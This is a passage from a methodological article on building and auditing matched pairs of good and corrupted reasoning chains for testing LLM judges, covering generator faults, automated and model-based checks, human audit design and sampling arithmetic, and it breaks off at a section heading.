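| Passes the good chain, fails the corrupted one | 60 | 74 |
| Passes both | 38 | 4 |
| Fails both | 2 | 4 |
| Fails the good chain, passes the corrupted one | 0 | 18 |
| **Correct choices between the two chains** | **96%** | **78%** |
| **Correct verdicts on single chains** | **80%** | **78%** |
| **Pairs with both verdicts right** | **60%** | **74%** |

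The figures for choices assume that each judge also gives a numerical grade. When A passes or fails both chains, it grades the good one higher in 36 of 40 pairs, while B does so in four of eight. A does much better than B at choosing the good chain and slightly better on single verdicts, but B does better when both verdicts in a pair have to be right.

A is the better judge for choosing between two solutions. B may be preferable for keeping faulty chains out of a training set, because it passes 22 corrupted chains and A passes 38. However, B also rejects 22 good chains, compared with two for A. If A's grades are available, a stricter cut-off might let it pass fewer corrupted chains while still rejecting few good ones.

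When the judge chooses between chains, JudgeBench's swap rule similarly controls for order bias by giving a score of zero to a judge that always picks the first chain.

The same principle works for groups larger than pairs. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) used five versions of each of 720 mathematical solutions, one of them unedited, and scored a judge only on solutions for which it had judged all five versions. Otherwise, missing verdicts could make the solutions in one condition harder than those in another.

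### Crossing generators with judges

If one model writes the whole test set, the results may depend on how judges react to that model's writing. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* reports that strong judges often passed fewer answers after reading Qwen3-8B's reasoning, while every judge passed more after reading DeepSeek-V3.1's.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, used three models as both writers and judges. For each question, a model altered one fact in the source passages, such as changing a 48% rise in attendance to 35%. All three models answered from the altered passages, and each then judged all three answers against the original passages. For the 275 questions that passed all checks, the table shows what percentage of the answers containing the planted error each judge flagged.

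| Judge | GPT-5.4's answers | Grok 4.3's answers | Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1 | 81.6 | 83.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 85.0 | 90.6 |

The full table shows that Gemini flags more errors than the other judges, whoever wrote the answer. A tester who had only Gemini's answers might conclude that Gemini is unusually strict with its own work, because it flagged 90.6% of the errors and the other judges averaged 84.5%. With only GPT's answers, the GPT judge would seem lenient with its own work, mostly because Gemini is among the judges it is compared with.

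Selvam and Ghosh therefore compare verdicts on the same answer. For a given answer, let $v_{\text{own}}$ be 1 if the model that wrote it flags it and 0 otherwise, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ record the verdicts of the other two models in the same way. The difference between the writer's own verdict and the average of the other two is

$$\Delta = v_{\text{own}} - \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2}.$$

Averaging over similar numbers of answers from all three writers largely cancels out each judge's general strictness, because each judge counts once as the writer and twice, at half weight, as one of the others. For answers with the planted error, the average difference between the writer and the other two judges was −0.5 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to +1.7), so the judges showed no clear tendency to overlook errors in their own answers.

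Crossing also helps distinguish difficult texts from weak judges. All three judges had their lowest F1, a score that both missed errors and false alarms reduce, on Grok's answers. A judge tested only on those would look worse than an equally good judge tested on GPT's. Some of the difficulty came from the labels, which recorded only the planted error, while the judges had to flag any error. A person reviewed 25 apparent false alarms and found that 22 were other real errors and none was a genuine false alarm.

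In a set of matched pairs, the model that makes the edits should be checked too. Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o had an advantage in judging flawed answers it had written, and it ranked sixth of seven. This doesn't rule out an advantage, since it might have ranked last on another model's edits. They also repeated the test with a second generator, which is more informative. The scores changed, but the judges' rankings stayed similar for four of the eight conditions they measured, with correlations of at least 0.84.

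Chen and colleagues instead drew the generator, the checking model and the judges from separate model families. This stops a judge from grading its own family's edits, but all the judges still see edits in one generator's style. Measuring how much that style affects their judgments requires edits by a second generator.

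## Which faulty pairs can a program or a second model catch?

A generator does not always make the edit the tester asked for, and a faulty pair can give the judge a score that doesn't reflect how well it judges. The table lists five common faults. In the third example, the tester wanted only an added sentence. In the others, the tester wanted a false total in place of 41.

| Fault | Pencil example | What a program can detect | What it can miss |
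|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | The corrupted chain repeats the good one | Identical text | A paraphrase with the same meaning |
| Text cut off | The chain stops at "36 + 5 =" | Odd length, or no final answer | A cut at the end of a sentence |
| Core altered by accident | The generator adds a distractor and also changes 41 to 42 | Any change in the core's wording | A core sentence that now refers to something else |
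| Flaw repaired later | "36 + 5 = 42. Wait, that should be 41." | Familiar phrases of correction | A correction in other words |
| Edit announced | "Here is the solution with a subtle mistake." | Familiar phrases of announcement | Any other wording |

If a chain labeled as corrupted was never edited, a judge that passes it is right, but the test counts a missed fault. If the corrupted chain stops halfway or contains a note pointing out the mistake, the judge gets credit without checking any reasoning. If the core was also changed by accident, the verdict is hard to interpret, because the judge may be reacting to that change or to the intended one.

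Repairs are the hardest of the five to find by rule. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) lists signs that a model has revised its reasoning, such as "Wait" and "On second thought". The list also includes "But" and "However", which are common in sound reasoning. The paper uses a model to make the decision and instructs that model to ignore minor arithmetic corrections. A tester looking for repaired flaws would have to drop that instruction, since a minor correction is enough to repair the pencil chain.

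*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), which tests whether models can recover from a bad start, filters out errors that are easy to repair. The researchers had two models continue from each of 495 wrong first steps and dropped any step from which either model still reached the right answer, leaving 301. This filter shows how easily a model could repair an error. In a matched pair, the later steps are already written, so the tester has to check whether those steps repair it.

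### A five-token limit

In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) describes a generation fault that none of the statistical checks he tried caught. He was testing whether judges prefer a correct answer to a wrong one in Turkish and English. For the Turkish items, a DeepSeek model wrote both answers about a short encyclopedia passage, while the English items came from an existing benchmark.

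One judge, GLM 5.2, scored about 0.64 on the Turkish items and 0.96 on the English ones. Ballı calls this score selection accuracy, though his methods section appears to define it as how often the judge makes the same choice when the labels change from A and B to 1 and 2. He read the 32-point gap as a weakness in Turkish, and further work seemed to confirm it:

- The gap had first appeared with 50 items. With 500, the estimate became more precise and the gap remained.
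- There was a plausible cause, because the developer's report on an earlier GLM model described training text that was mostly Chinese and English.
- When a Gemini model wrote the Turkish answers instead, GLM's score rose from 0.61 to 1.00. Ballı concluded that the effect came from an interaction between the writer and the judge, and made this his central result.

Then he read twenty of the items, and none contained a proper wrong answer. Across the set, 81.0% of the supposed wrong answers began with conversational filler, such as the Turkish for "of course", and broke off. Another 12.2% repeated the correct answer word for word, and the remaining 6.8% were other fragments. The program used the same five-token limit for judging and for writing. That was enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B", but it cut DeepSeek's answers to about two words. Gemini's answers came through separate code without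 that limit, so swapping the generators had also removed the fault.

Ballı raised the limit to 300 tokens and told the generator not to use conversational openings. After these changes, 98.8% of the wrong answers were valid, and GLM scored 1.00. On a separate measure, the share of pairs in which GLM picked the correct answer rose from 0.845 to 0.99.

The fault also distorted a real effect. As a judge, DeepSeek had to choose between a plain answer and the same answer with a bullet point in front. It chose the bulleted version 43% of the time for Turkish answers of one or two words, and 81% of the time for answers of at least sixteen. Tested only on the short answers, it would have seemed to prefer plain text.

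Reading the answers exposed the fault, but a simple program could have caught it earlier. Ballı had compared the answers' lengths and found that DeepSeek's averaged two words and Gemini's about 45. He thought this partly explained the results, because very short answers would be hardest for the judge with the weakest Turkish. A rule that halted the run at two-word answers would have prevented this mistake, and a search for duplicates would have found the 12.2%. Model interfaces also usually report when a reply has reached its length limit.

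A length rule needs a threshold that suits the task. The correct answers in the English benchmark averaged 2.2 words, about the same as the truncated Turkish ones, so the tester has to compare an answer's length with what the prompt asked for.

### Edits made by rule and answers written freely

Ballı explains the failure with an idea from software testing, the test oracle, which is a procedure that decides mechanically whether an output is correct. If a program makes a wrong answer by changing a number in a correct one, the tester has an oracle, because another program can apply the same change and compare the results. If a model writes the wrong answer freely, the tester has no expected text to compare it with, so a two-word answer, for example, might be a complete reply or the start of a longer one.

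In one demonstration, a program was set to replace the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences but to skip some at random. It skipped 20. Comparing each sentence with its original correctly sorted all 50 as changed or unchanged, without any model calls or human reading.

This control is easier than the original problem because its only fault was an unchanged sentence, which a comparison of the two texts will always find. The same comparison would have found the duplicates among DeepSeek's answers, even though a model wrote them. But if the program had changed the number and then cut the sentence short, the item would have passed because the two texts would differ. To catch that error, the tester has to rerun the rule and require an exact match with its output. Ballı's distinction still holds, since only an edit made by a rule has an exact expected output.

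A string comparison can show that text has changed, but not whether the change is an error. For example, a program could replace the numbers in the distractor "Twelve pencils can lie in 3 rows of 4" with 2 and 6, and the sentence would still be true. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) deliberately made 60 such harmless edits to records of AI agents working with patient data, such as adding a trailing zero to a number. A string comparison would flag all 60, but none affects the correct verdict.

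A well-designed rule reduces this risk. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* replaces one number that is 40% to 70% of the way through a solution and doesn't appear in the question or the answer. In the pencil chain, only 36 and 41 qualify. But the second step contains 41 twice, and changing one of them gives "36 + 5 = 47, so she starts with 41 pencils", which a judge might reasonably take for a typing error. When Ghafouri's program multiplies a drug dose by ten, it avoids a similar inconsistency by also updating any mention of the dose in the agent's final answer.

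A rule-based program also misses any error it wasn't written to check for. In 38 of Ghafouri's edited records, the editing program had deleted a laboratory check that should have come before an order, and the original benchmark's automatic grader accepted all 38. Ghafouri had therefore chosen the good records with a stricter program, which confirms, among other things, that the required checks took place.

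A tester can let a model write the errors and still keep much of the protection of a rule. In *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), models inserted medical errors into answers and declared every change. A program then checked that it could reconstruct the edited answer from the declared changes, so an undeclared change to the rest of the text would fail. It also limited the edits for each kind of error. A wrong dose could remove at most six tokens and add at most six, while an omission could remove any number but add at most three. For matched chains, the tester could add a rule that no declared change may touch the retained core. The program still can't check whether a new dose is dangerous.

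### How many items to read

Because no rule covers every fault, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each generation condition before calculating any results. The number comes from a short derivation. Suppose a share $p$ of the items is faulty and the reader recognises every fault. A randomly chosen item is sound with probability $1-p$, so $n$ items are all sound with probability $(1-p)^n$. To have confidence $C$ of seeing at least one fault, the reader needs

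$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln(1-p)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For 99% confidence and a fault rate of 30%, the reader needs 4.605 / 0.357 = 12.9 items, which rounds up to 13. At a fault rate of 10%, the reader needs 44.

Readers don't recognise every fault. Truncated text is obvious, but the people in Sun and colleagues' experiment were close to chance on missing steps. If a reader recognises a share $s$ of the faults, an item reveals a fault with probability $ps$ instead of $p$, and the rule becomes

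$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-ps)}.$$

The table shows the number of items needed for 99% confidence.

| Faulty items | Reader recognises all faults | Half of them | A fifth of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 17 | 44 |
| 30% | 13 | 29 | 75 |
| 20% | 21 | 44 | 113 |
| 10% | 44 | 90 | 228 |

Twenty items are therefore plenty for finding a fault like Ballı's, which affected every item, but not for finding rare or subtle ones. If 10% of items are faulty, a reader who recognises every fault will find at least one in a sample of twenty 88% of the time, and a reader who recognises half of them will do so 64% of the time. The rule covers only the chance of seeing a fault. Estimating how common faults are takes a larger sample and an interval around the result.

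Checking each kind of edit separately can save a lot of reading. Suppose a test set combines ten kinds of edit in equal numbers, and one kind has failed completely. The fault rate across the whole set is 10%, so a reader sampling at random needs 44 items for a 99% chance of seeing a faulty one. Reading one item of each kind would expose the failure in ten items.

### A second model as the reader

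A second model can check every item, including those that no rule covers. *HalluPeer* (2026), which plants false statements in scientific peer reviews, has a model compare each edited sentence with the original and discards edits that don't change the meaning. This catches paraphrases that a string comparison would miss. *Critical or Compliant?* also has a model confirm that the intended kind of error is present and that other kinds are absent. In *SynthCorp* (2026), a platform for building benchmarks, a program checks nine of 14 error types and a model checks the other five, whose requirements are written in ordinary language. This division is sensible because the program costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time.

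In the tests by Dev and colleagues, GPT-4o mini wrote the edits for three of the benchmarks and Gemini 3 Pro checked that they had the intended effect. When Gemini returned a safety error, GPT-4o mini checked its own edit instead. Safety errors are probably most common on the most harmful texts, so this weaker check would have been used mainly on those.

People had to repair most of the agent transcripts that the generator was supposed to make worse, but only two of the 16 it was supposed to improve. Dev and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the generator's safety guardrails. A checker can reject failed edits, but it can't make the generator produce edits that its guardrails block.

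After their program's check, Farrow and colleagues used a second model to check that each edit contained the intended error, that the error could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text was still fluent. If an edit failed either check, the generator got the feedback and one more attempt. The pipeline discarded edits that failed again. Limiting retries is wise, because each new attempt is another chance to produce a bad edit that passes the checks. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the accepted edits judged that the error would change diagnosis or treatment in 80.3% of their verdicts, but in only 50% for invented evidence.

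The checker's instructions can also be wrong. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,533 user messages from real conversations with an AI companion. Each message has a reference reply written by a model and a record of the earlier messages that the reply depends on. These aren't matched pairs, but their labels need the same kind of check. A model that had no part in building them audited every item. The first instruction given to this model misdescribed the reference replies for messages that open a conversation, and it didn't cover one group of messages written by the companion.

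| | First instruction | Corrected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Items audited | 1,533 | 1,530 |
| Items with a major finding | 952 | 633 |
| Major findings about the wording of a recorded reason only | 396 | 91 |
| Items flagged as having a material problem | 459 | 443 |

With the first instruction, 62% of the items seemed to have a major fault. Correcting the instruction reduced this to 41%, mostly by removing complaints about wording. The flags for material problems, which are the more important measure, hardly changed, and the two audits agreed on them for 94% of the items. But people who read flagged items confirmed a defect in only half to three quarters of them, depending on the type of item.

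To look for missed faults, people also read 119 items that the auditor had not flagged, and found no defective reply or reference. By the reading rule, this makes it unlikely (at 95% confidence) that more than about 2.5% of the unflagged items are faulty. Behnam and colleagues call this a bound on the miss rate, but the miss rate is the share of all faults that the auditor fails to flag. About 1,090 items had no material flag, so up to 27 could be faulty. If between 220 and 330 of the flagged items have real defects, the auditor could be missing up to about a tenth of all the faults.

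The benchmark also passes all 26 of its program checks. Behnam and colleagues call this "a weak property", because passing shows only that the files are consistent. A program can confirm that a cited message exists but not that it supports the answer. Before repairs, a model audit found content defects in 51.3% of the items in a separate set of written questions. The builders had rewritten the conversations late in the process, so a question might refer to a Tuesday when the cited message now referred to a Wednesday.

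### When the checker shares the generator's blind spots

How much a checker helps depends on which faults it misses. Suppose a share $f$ of the generated pairs is faulty, and the checker misses a share $m$ of those but never rejects a sound pair. The fault rate among the pairs it accepts is

$$\frac{fm}{fm + 1 - f}.$$

If 20% of the pairs are faulty and the checker misses a tenth of them, 2.4% of the accepted pairs are faulty. A second checker that also misses a tenth, independently of the first, would reduce this to 0.25%. If it misses exactly the same pairs, the rate stays at 2.4%, but the tester will wrongly believe it has fallen.

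Using the generator to check its own work is the riskiest choice. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six fairly small models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. For every model, the odds of accepting an error were higher when the error was its own, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5 after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were. Hiding the original answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't help much, since it made the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases.

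Selvam and Ghosh found no such tendency among three stronger models. Those models checked text against source passages, so they could look up each fact instead of relying on their own reading of an image. A checker that can compare the two members of a pair also has a reference for finding the change, but not for deciding whether an unfamiliar theorem is false.

Choosing a different model helps, but it is unclear how much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or architecture, but also when both are more accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models also made nearly all the errors that a different kind of judge made confidently. Some of these may not be errors, because the human labels could reflect conventions that the rubric never stated.

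*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. On such tasks, a second model would have a good chance of catching what the first one missed, if the tester investigates disagreements. But if both models consistently make the same error, there is no disagreement to investigate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) also describes this limit.

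Farrow and colleagues drew their generators and their final checker from different developers, but the checker, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of two models that selected which kinds of error suited each answer. The generator received both models' reasoning. If Luna was wrong about what counts as a missed drug interaction, it could both suggest a bad edit and approve it.

Asking a narrower question can help catch errors. Jin and colleagues had the model reduce a disputed answer to one visible detail, then asked a fresh copy to report that detail without seeing the competing answers. This caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the correctly accepted ones. For the pencil chain, the equivalent question is "What is 36 + 5?", which a calculator can answer without any model's blind spots.

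A checker's blind spots can also make a test too easy. If the checker can't detect a subtle error, it classifies the intended error as missing, and the pipeline discards a sound pair. The remaining errors are mostly ones that this kind of model can detect, so a similar model will look like a better judge than it is. A tester can estimate how often this happens by keeping the rejected pairs and having a person read a random sample.

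## What do human graders check, and how?

A program can confirm that the three pencil calculations appear word for word in both chains, but a reader has to judge whether the sentence about rows of pencils is true, irrelevant and harmless to the steps around it. In a conformity audit, graders answer questions like these for some or all of the pairs. The questions come from the generation rubric, because each rule can be turned into a question with a required answer.

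### The audit form

The rubric for the pencil pair requires one true, irrelevant sentence, an unchanged core and an answer of 35. This form covers those rules.

| The grader reads | Question | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good chain alone | Is every step correct? | Yes |
| Good chain alone | Does every step help to reach the answer? | Yes |
| Corrupted chain alone | Is every sentence true? | Yes |
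| Corrupted chain alone | Is the final answer 35? | Yes |
| Corrupted chain alone | Does the text read naturally? | Yes |
| Both chains | Do the three calculations mean the same in both? | Yes |
| Both chains | Is the added sentence irrelevant, and not redundant or misleading? | Yes |
| Both chains | Is anything else different? | No |

Graders answer each question separately, rather than giving one verdict on the whole pair, so that the tester can tell what to repair. If the generator had written "Twelve pencils can lie in 3 rows of 5", the pair would fail because the sentence is false. If it had written "So she has 41 pencils before giving any away", the sentence would be true but redundant, and the pair would fail because that is the wrong kind of distractor.

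An irrelevant sentence always reads a little oddly, so graders need a definition of "naturally". A workable definition is that the sentence matches the rest of the chain in grammar, tone and notation, and that nothing in the text reveals the edit. *Long Listening Thoughts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to produce training data for models that reason about sound. The language model worked from written descriptions of the audio, so graders looked for phrases such as "according to the metadata", which would reveal the hidden description.

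Graders should answer the questions about single chains before they see the pair. Once they have compared the two texts, they know which sentence the generator added and can no longer tell whether they would have noticed it without the comparison.

The questions about the pair reveal faults that graders can't find by reading either chain alone. *MM-CoT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can pick the only valid chain of events for an image or video from several candidates. Its graders discarded 12.4% of the chains that matched the image, because one of the supposedly invalid alternatives could also have been right.

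Graders need a separate question about the final answer because their opinion of it affects what they report about the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 people each read one explanation of a moral judgment about an image and said whether the reasoning contained an error. When the explanation had no planted error, 4% of readers reported an error if the judgment matched the benchmark's label, compared with 27% if it didn't.

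The wording of a question affects how consistently graders answer it. For *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026), two people and a Gemini model judged whether each of 1,000 corrupted chains was coherent, failing only those that were unreadable, unrelated to the question or gibberish. The two people had a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kim and colleagues instead asked whether a flawed chain was "plausibly incorrect", meaning that a listener could believably have made the mistake. Graders said yes 77% of the time, but two graders of the same chain agreed only 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.07.

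The coherence question is easier to answer because it has a clear boundary, but it checks less. A "corrupted" chain with no error would pass. The plausibility question has the same gap because it assumes there is an error. To find out whether the edit worked, a tester has to ask whether the chain is actually wrong.

The overall conformity rate tends to fall as the number of questions grows. If 2% of pairs fail each of the eight questions in the pencil form, independently, about 15% of pairs fail at least one. Testers should therefore publish the rate for each question as well as the share of pairs that pass them all. In *Critical or Compliant?*, two graders checked a sample of 120 edited chains. They found the intended error in 95.8% and an unintended extra error in 3.3%, and judged that 97.5% had stayed coherent. Depending on how much these failures overlap, between 90% and 95.8% of the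 chains passed all three checks.

### Four audits

Published audits differ in almost every choice, and the table compares four of them. Kim and colleagues audited pairs that each contain a short chain and a longer version that continues it. In half of the pairs, the short chain contains a planted mistake that the continuation is meant to correct.

| Audit | Graders | Items read | Main questions | Failed items |
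|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Critical or Compliant?*, chains before editing | The authors | All 800 | Is anything missing, contradictory or invented? Is the chain coherent? | Regenerated |
| Chen and colleagues, MM-CoT | Human annotators | A random 10% | Is the middle event visible? Is the illogical alternative strictly invalid? | Batch regenerated if over 10% failed |
| Kim and colleagues | 12 volunteer graduate students, two per pair | 96 pairs | Does the chain mention sounds that aren't there? Does the continuation correct the mistake? | Counted |
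| *EST-PRM* | Three graduate researchers | 500 edited chains | Is the answer unchanged? Is the reasoning still valid? | Reportedly removed |

*Critical or Compliant?* is the only one of the four papers in which human graders read the source chains in full. Checking them is sensible, because a fault in a source chain ends up in every version made from it.

### Who grades

Authors know the rubric best and cost nothing extra, but they also want their dataset to pass. The moral-judgment study reduced this risk by having its authors grade independently, without knowing which experimental condition each chain would end up in, and by calculating agreement before they discussed any disputes. They agreed on 96.6% of the chains, with a kappa of 0.87, and most disputes were about borderline omissions.

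Review by a single author is a much weaker check. For *CrossTrace* (2026), a dataset of reasoning extracted from scientific papers, the first author reviewed 150 records and found no invented steps among 678. The paper cautions that this is one person's assessment. For *MPBench* (2025), one co-author and two undergraduate volunteers checked 300 items with generated errors. With a mixed panel, a tester can see whether the author is more lenient than the others.

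Outside graders need to know the subject. The five volunteers who checked *PRMBench* had a bachelor's degree or equivalent, which may not be enough for competition mathematics. *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems, required its graders to have competition experience, study a written tutorial and agree with experts on at least 80% of a 30-item test.

Even 80% is a low pass mark when faults are rare. Suppose 4% of pairs are faulty and a grader misjudges 10% of both the sound and the faulty pairs. The grader would probably pass the test but would report faults in 13% of pairs, and most of those reports would be wrong.

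Having several graders helps only if the tester decides how to combine their verdicts. Kim and colleagues had two people check each chain for mentions of sounds with no basis in the audio. Both flagged the chain in 5% of cases, and at least one did in 26%. The team interprets most of the flags raised by only one person as borderline judgments, but some could be real faults that the other person missed. Telling these apart would require a further check.

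A majority vote is a poor way to find subtle faults. If each of three graders independently notices a fault 30% of the time, at least two notice it only 22% of the time, while at least one does 66% of the time. Accepting every flag would create too many false alarms, though. If each grader wrongly flags 5% of sound pairs, 14% of sound pairs would get a flag. Rechecking every pair that gets a flag is better. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* describes a thorough version of this, in which hired annotators and an internal group each labelled the whole benchmark, and the researchers then rechecked every disagreement against the evidence. The annotation took about 500 hours of skilled work.

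### What graders are told

A grader who knows that a sentence is supposed to be irrelevant can check it quickly, but may also be too quick to agree that it is. The best evidence comes from other kinds of labelling. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that people who see a proposed label for an object in an image tend to accept it too readily, partly because most cases are clear and they settle into a rhythm. Mixing objects of all classes and proposing no label reduced this bias, but was about twice as costly. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people correcting AI-generated entries for tables of emissions data had a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected. People who liked AI more missed more errors, while those who liked it less were more accurate overall, though they sometimes changed correct entries.

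Hiding the intended label also has a drawback, because graders may miss the planted fault. The 800 readers in *Critical or Compliant?* knew only that they should look for a factual or logical error. They flagged 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details, but only 39.4% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the explanations with no planted error. An audit that discarded every edit such readers missed would have lost most of the omissions, including many that were what the researchers wanted.

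The two graders who found the intended error in 95.8% of the sample knew the list of error types and were checking for a particular one. They may also have been more skilled or more careful than the 800 readers, so this doesn't prove that the information explains their result. A test with a model as the judge isolates the effect of the instructions, because the chains stayed the same.

| Instruction to the model | Omissions flagged | Sound chains flagged |
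|---|---|---|
| Look for any factual or logical error | 31% | 20% |
| Look for any of three defined types of error | 79% | 20% |
| Check especially for a missing premise | 90% | 50% |

Defining the error types more than doubled detection without adding false alarms. When pointed towards one type, the model found a few more omissions but also objected to half the sound chains. People may respond differently, but the result suggests that a good default for an audit is to define all the possible faults without revealing which one the pair is supposed to contain.

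Graders can also work in two passes. In the first, they read good and corrupted chains in mixed order, without labels, and note anything wrong or unnecessary. This shows how noticeable the edit is and how often graders object to good chains. In the second, they see the pair and the intended edit, and answer the remaining questions, including whether the corrupted chain matches that edit. The drawback is that they have to read much of the material twice.

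Graders should use a marked-up comparison, with the added words in colour, in the second pass. It makes accidental changes easy to spot but draws attention away from the unmarked text. For example, the step "Subtract 6 from this number" would stay unmarked even if the inserted sentence changed which number "this number" seems to refer to. Graders should therefore reread the core steps in context.

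### Which pairs they read

A simple random sample estimates the fault rate of the whole dataset but can hide a problem with one kind of edit. In a stratified sample, graders read a set number of pairs for each kind. In the *EST-PRM* audit, 3.6% of chains with added restatements were invalid, compared with 11.3% of chains with reordered steps and 1.1% of chains with confidence markers. The equally weighted average of these rates is 5.3%, which would not show that reordering was the main problem.

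The average must also weight each type of edit by its share of the dataset. If four fifths of the edits were reorderings and the rest were split evenly between the other two types, the same three rates would give an overall fault rate of 9.5%.

Stratifying a sample by error type doesn't help readers if the researchers publish only the combined result. The sample of 120 edited chains in *Critical or Compliant?* contained 40 for each type of error, and about five of the 120 lacked the intended error. If all five were meant to contain the same type of error, the failure rate for that type would be 12.5%, compared with the published 4.2% for the whole sample.

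Some teams use a sample to accept or reject a whole batch. Chen and colleagues regenerated any MM-CoT batch in which more than 10% of the sampled items had errors. *MM-THEBench* (2026), another benchmark for reasoning about images and video, also uses a 10% sample but requires only that fewer than 30% of items be unqualified.

How well such a rule works depends on batch size, which the MM-CoT paper doesn't give. Suppose a fifth of the items in a batch are faulty. If the batch has 500 items, graders read 50 and accept it with up to five errors, which happens about 4% of the time. If it has 100 items, they read ten and accept it with at most one error, which happens 36% of the time. The smaller batch is nine times as likely to be accepted, even though the rule's percentages are the same. A minimum batch size would fix this.

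Even when the rule works as intended, accepted batches still contain faulty items. A batch of 500 with an 8% fault rate contains about 40, and a 10% sample will include only four of them on average.

### What happens to failed pairs

Counting the failures without removing them is reasonable when the dataset is too large to clean by hand. Kim and colleagues generated 1.6 million chains for training, so removing a few faulty ones from a sample of 96 pairs would have made no difference. A test set of a few hundred pairs is small enough for people to read in full, and each faulty pair can affect a judge's score.

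Removing rejected chains is simple, but it can change what the test measures. Besides the 10% check, the MM-CoT paper describes a larger review in which 15 paid doctoral students and researchers assessed more than 10,000 candidate chains. It reports that errors fell from 9.4% to 0.86%, but doesn't explain how this review relates to the 10% check. The reviewers rejected 15.1% of the chains, more than the initial error rate, because they also removed chains that were plausible but not definitely right. They rejected 21.5% of the chains about intentions and causes, compared with 8.2% of those about poses and attributes. Strict removal therefore reduced the share of chains that required the most interpretation.

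Repairing flawed solutions keeps difficult items in the dataset but takes more work. Graders for *OMIBench* corrected the model-written solutions as they checked them. Graders for *MM-THEBench* added missing steps, and could mark a question as too complex after spending five minutes on it. In a matched pair, a repair to the core must be made in both chains, or it becomes a second difference between them. Someone other than the person who made the repair should then go through the form again.

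### Faults in chains that nobody read

In the *EST-PRM* audit, three researchers in mathematics or language processing graded the chains independently, without seeing the process reward models' scores. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a coefficient similar to kappa), was 0.82. According to the paper, they also did not know which edit each chain had received. They could often have guessed, though, because many of the inserted sentences began with stock phrases such as "Let me restate", and the grading instructions included specific checks for restatements and reorderings.

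The graders also found that the final answer had changed in 5.9% of the reordered chains, although the paper describes it as preserved "in every case by construction". A program could have found such changes in the whole dataset by comparing the final answers before and after the edit.

The paper is less clear about what happened to the invalid chains. The researchers say they filtered them out, leaving 4,687 of the original 5,000. But according to the limitations section, people checked only 500 chains. If those were divided equally among the three edits, the reported rates amount to about 27 invalid chains, far fewer than the 313 removed. Unreadable output could account for some of the rest. Software failed to extract an answer from 2.4% of the chains, or about 120, but the researchers say they labelled these by hand. Even if they dropped all 120, more than half of the removals would remain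 unexplained.

The removals also seem too few to have eliminated the problem. The results for all three edits cover the same 4,687 chains, so each of the original 5,000 presumably had a reordered version. At a fault rate of 11.3%, about 565 of those versions would be invalid. Even if all 313 removed chains were among them, about 250 invalid reorderings would remain, or 5% of the final set. The 11.3% comes from a sample of perhaps 167 chains, so the true rate could be as low as 7%, but even that would mean about 350 invalid versions, more than the 313 removed. A judge should give an invalid reordering a lower score, so some of the measured sensitivity to reordering may not be a weakness.

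Reading a sample can lead to a cleaner dataset if the tester uses it to find the cause of the faults. The paper attributes the faults in the reorderings to failures in the program that tracks which steps depend on which. The researchers could have corrected that program, run it on all 5,000 chains and audited a fresh sample, or they could have read every reordered chain. The paper mentions neither option and gives no rule for removing unread chains.

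A separate review covered 200 of the roughly 2,500 chains in which a model had planted an error before any of the three edits. According to the paper, 98% kept the style of the original, and 100% of the "validated" chains reached a wrong answer because of the planted error. The 100% figure means little if a chain had to reach a wrong answer to count as validated. The paper doesn't report how many chains failed validation, which would be more informative.

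## What does an agreement rate measure?

Papers often report an audit as a single figure, such as "96% agreement". That figure may be the conformity rate, the share of audited pairs that follow the generation rubric. It may also be how often the graders agreed with each other, or how often they agreed with the label the generator was supposed to produce. These three measures can differ even for a single pair. Suppose the generator had to add one irrelevant sentence to the pencil chain and change nothing else, and two graders read the result.

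| What the generator did | What the graders report | Do they agree with each other? | Do they agree with the intended label? | Does the pair conform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added "Twelve pencils can lie in 3 rows of 4" | Both: irrelevant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Added "So she has 41 pencils before giving any away" | Both: redundant | Yes | No | No |
| Added the rows sentence, but also changed 41 to 42 | Both: irrelevant, with a damaged core | Yes | Yes | No |
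| Added "A box holds a dozen pencils" | One: irrelevant. The other: redundant | No | Only one does | Unsettled |

Graders can agree completely that a pair is faulty, so high agreement between them is no evidence that the pairs are good.

### A kappa of 0.93 with a quarter of the chains failing

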